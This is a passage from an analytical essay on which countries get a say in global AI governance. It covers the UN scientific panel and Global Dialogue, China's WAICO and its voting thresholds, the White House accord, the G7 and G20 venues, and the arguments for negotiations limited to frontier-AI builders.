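When governments don't draft standards themselves, companies with the money to do so can fill the gap. In 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Those governments had seats at ITU but no draft of their own.

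### The UN's panel and dialogue

The advisory body wanted the UN to create a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a fund and an AI office. Governments discussed the subject at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, but *Architecture Without an Architect?* says there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new structure. Governments kept the proposals for the panel and the dialogue.

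The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and 72 countries not voting. The members come from all five UN regions and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan member doesn't speak for Kenya. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

The panel assesses evidence but can't regulate anyone, as Dickinson points out in *AI explained*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. A government without its own experts can still use the findings, for example by citing the panel when it asks a developer for test results. The developer would find that harder to dismiss than one ministry's opinion. The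 panel expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is far more than took part in any of the seven earlier initiatives, but 30 members did not send a delegation. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, acknowledged criticism that the organisers couldn't accommodate all members, according to the Global Network Initiative.

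The co-chairs had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions suggest that a forum with more governments may spend more time on skills and computing power, which is awkward for people who hope that wider participation will lead to stronger rules for frontier AI.

The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarised a July discussion in which some participants saw the Geneva talks as the first real opportunity for governments from the Global South to influence global AI governance. Others found them abstract and couldn't see what would follow.

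### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping announced it in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called it an answer to the call of the Global South, and António Guterres told the same audience, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

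Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were less impressed. They thought WAICO had few commitments, no Western members and few African ones. But Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) counted 10 African countries among the first 29 signatories. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, so at least a third of them were African. African countries therefore make up a much larger share of WAICO's members than of the institutes' network.

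WAICO's Council will make its decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. At least two-thirds of the members must be present, and the Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, as Magliveras (2026) explains. The table shows how few votes a decision could take if only the minimum number of members attended and all of them voted.

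| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

(Magliveras gives 13 votes for an organisation of 29, but 13 is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) With 38 members, 18 countries could outvote or bypass the other 20. The first row is the more immediate concern, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China ratified first, in November. If two others follow and the rest are slow to ratify, three governments could settle the Council's rules of procedure before most of the African signatories have a vote.

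Countries can join both China's group and America's. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the China-led WAICO agreement and joined the US-led Pax Silica declaration. Small states may do best by belonging to both, as long as neither side makes them choose.

### Venues with few seats

Some of the fastest decisions involve very few governments. On 29 September 2026, leading American companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

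The standards would then come four months after the accord was signed, while the Geneva dialogue will have gone ten months between meetings. Poorer countries could benefit from the audits without paying for them. But no other government is a party to the accord, so none can insist that the auditors look for faults that appear in Hausa, or object if Washington loosens the standards.

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders had a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. France also involved India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea in the discussions. Guests can argue for changes to the G7's declarations, but only members adopt them.

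Britain plans to work through a somewhat larger group, the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Mexico. Most low-income countries would have to rely on the African Union, whose 55 members share one seat. The union's members would need to agree on a common position early, because a first draft is much easier to influence than a text the largest G20 members have already settled.

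### Whether a seat changes the text

The AI summits are the best example so far of commitments changing when a poorer country had more influence. In Seoul in 2024, with South Korea and Britain as hosts, frontier AI companies promised to define which risks were so severe that they wouldn't develop or release a model unless they could reduce those risks. In New Delhi in February 2026, with India as host, companies made new promises to improve understanding of how people use AI and to strengthen tests across languages and cultures. India's government presented these promises as a way to champion multilingual AI for the Global South.

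Multilingual testing addresses a documented weakness in AI safeguards, and the Seoul summit seems unlikely to have produced the same two promises. But proving who added them would require the successive drafts, and some companies may have wanted multilingual tests anyway to win Indian customers. India also set the agenda, an advantage that a delegation from Chad would not have had at the same summit. Chad might still benefit if a company that learns to test in Telugu goes on to test in Chadian Arabic.

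It isn't yet clear whether the companies will keep these promises. They are supposed to report their progress through channels such as the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, which grew out of a G7 process. Only 25 organisations from nine countries had reported under it by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The next summit, hosted by Switzerland, will show whether a rich host country keeps language testing on the agenda.

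In Geneva, by contrast, the presence of 163 delegations has so far changed very little. Governments had ranked capacity-building first, and in *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress. The co-chairs noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, but their summary doesn't oblige anyone to provide it, because the General Assembly created the dialogue as a forum for discussion. The second session might lead to more, but it will have the same limited powers.

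The power of a venue matters as much as the number of seats. India got its priority into a text that companies signed, but the priorities of the governments in Geneva went into a summary that required no signatures. Smaller countries can sometimes get further by working together before a global meeting. Malaysia used its chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to help establish an ASEAN AI Safety Network in 2025. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wanted a permanent institution so that the work would outlast the governments that began it, and warned that standards would be strong only on paper without enforcement.

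### The case for starting with the builders

Some people would leave most countries out of the first negotiations on frontier AI because only a few governments can order a frontier developer to stop, so an agreement among those few would deal with most of the danger. Every additional government also brings its own demands. If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a given text, two would both accept it 98% of the time, but all 193 would accept it only about 14% of the time.

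Diplomats redraft a text until countries accept it, but that takes time and often weakens the result. Majority voting is quicker, but Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* associates unanimity with better compliance and a lower risk that some members will exploit others. The United States and China would be unlikely to obey a rule on training frontier AI models that 150 other countries had passed over their objections.

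The AI summits moved away from catastrophic risk as more countries became involved. Someone who prefers that a small group of countries set the rules could reasonably conclude that poorer countries would give up limits on dangerous AI in return for data centres.

Some historical evidence supports this. In a book reviewed in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas finds that arms-control norms have often taken shape in small, informal groups of like-minded people. The Montreal Protocol began in 1987 with about two dozen signatories and now includes every UN member.

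The countries building AI aren't ready to agree either. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that expose confidential model weights. The existing small groups weren't designed to get around this problem. The G7 and the White House accord leave out China, and WAICO leaves out the United States, which saves time but means they can't end the race between the two countries. The G20 includes both, which is a good reason to take the Manchester Compact seriously even though it will have more members to satisfy.

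A deal between builders would also soon depend on other countries, because a developer could move large training runs to a country that had no part in writing the rule. The advisory body thinks global rules are needed to detect incidents that cross borders. Even the Montreal Protocol's small original group needed China and India, and had to offer them money to join.

American and Chinese negotiators are unlikely to notice that a safeguard fails in Hausa, and they might both be content with a licensing rule that keeps new competitors out. People affected by such a rule have a claim to be heard even if they can't improve it. The advisory body bases that claim on equity, and many governments would find it more persuasive than any argument about expertise.

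How many countries need to take part depends on the decision. The United States and China could agree to pause the largest training runs with only a few other countries involved, and waiting for all 193 UN member states to sign would be a mistake if the danger were close. A common format for incident reports is nearly useless unless many countries adopt it, so those countries should help design it. Swahili speakers need to be involved from the start in tests conducted in Swahili.

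Even a deal between the two builders might give other countries a role. Each side would want proof that the other had stopped, and neither would readily admit the other's officials to its data centres. Both might find it easier to accept inspectors from countries outside the race, if those inspectors could check what the machines were doing without seeing the model weights. Kenya, India and Singapore already have people who test AI models, but few poorer countries could supply inspectors without years of training.
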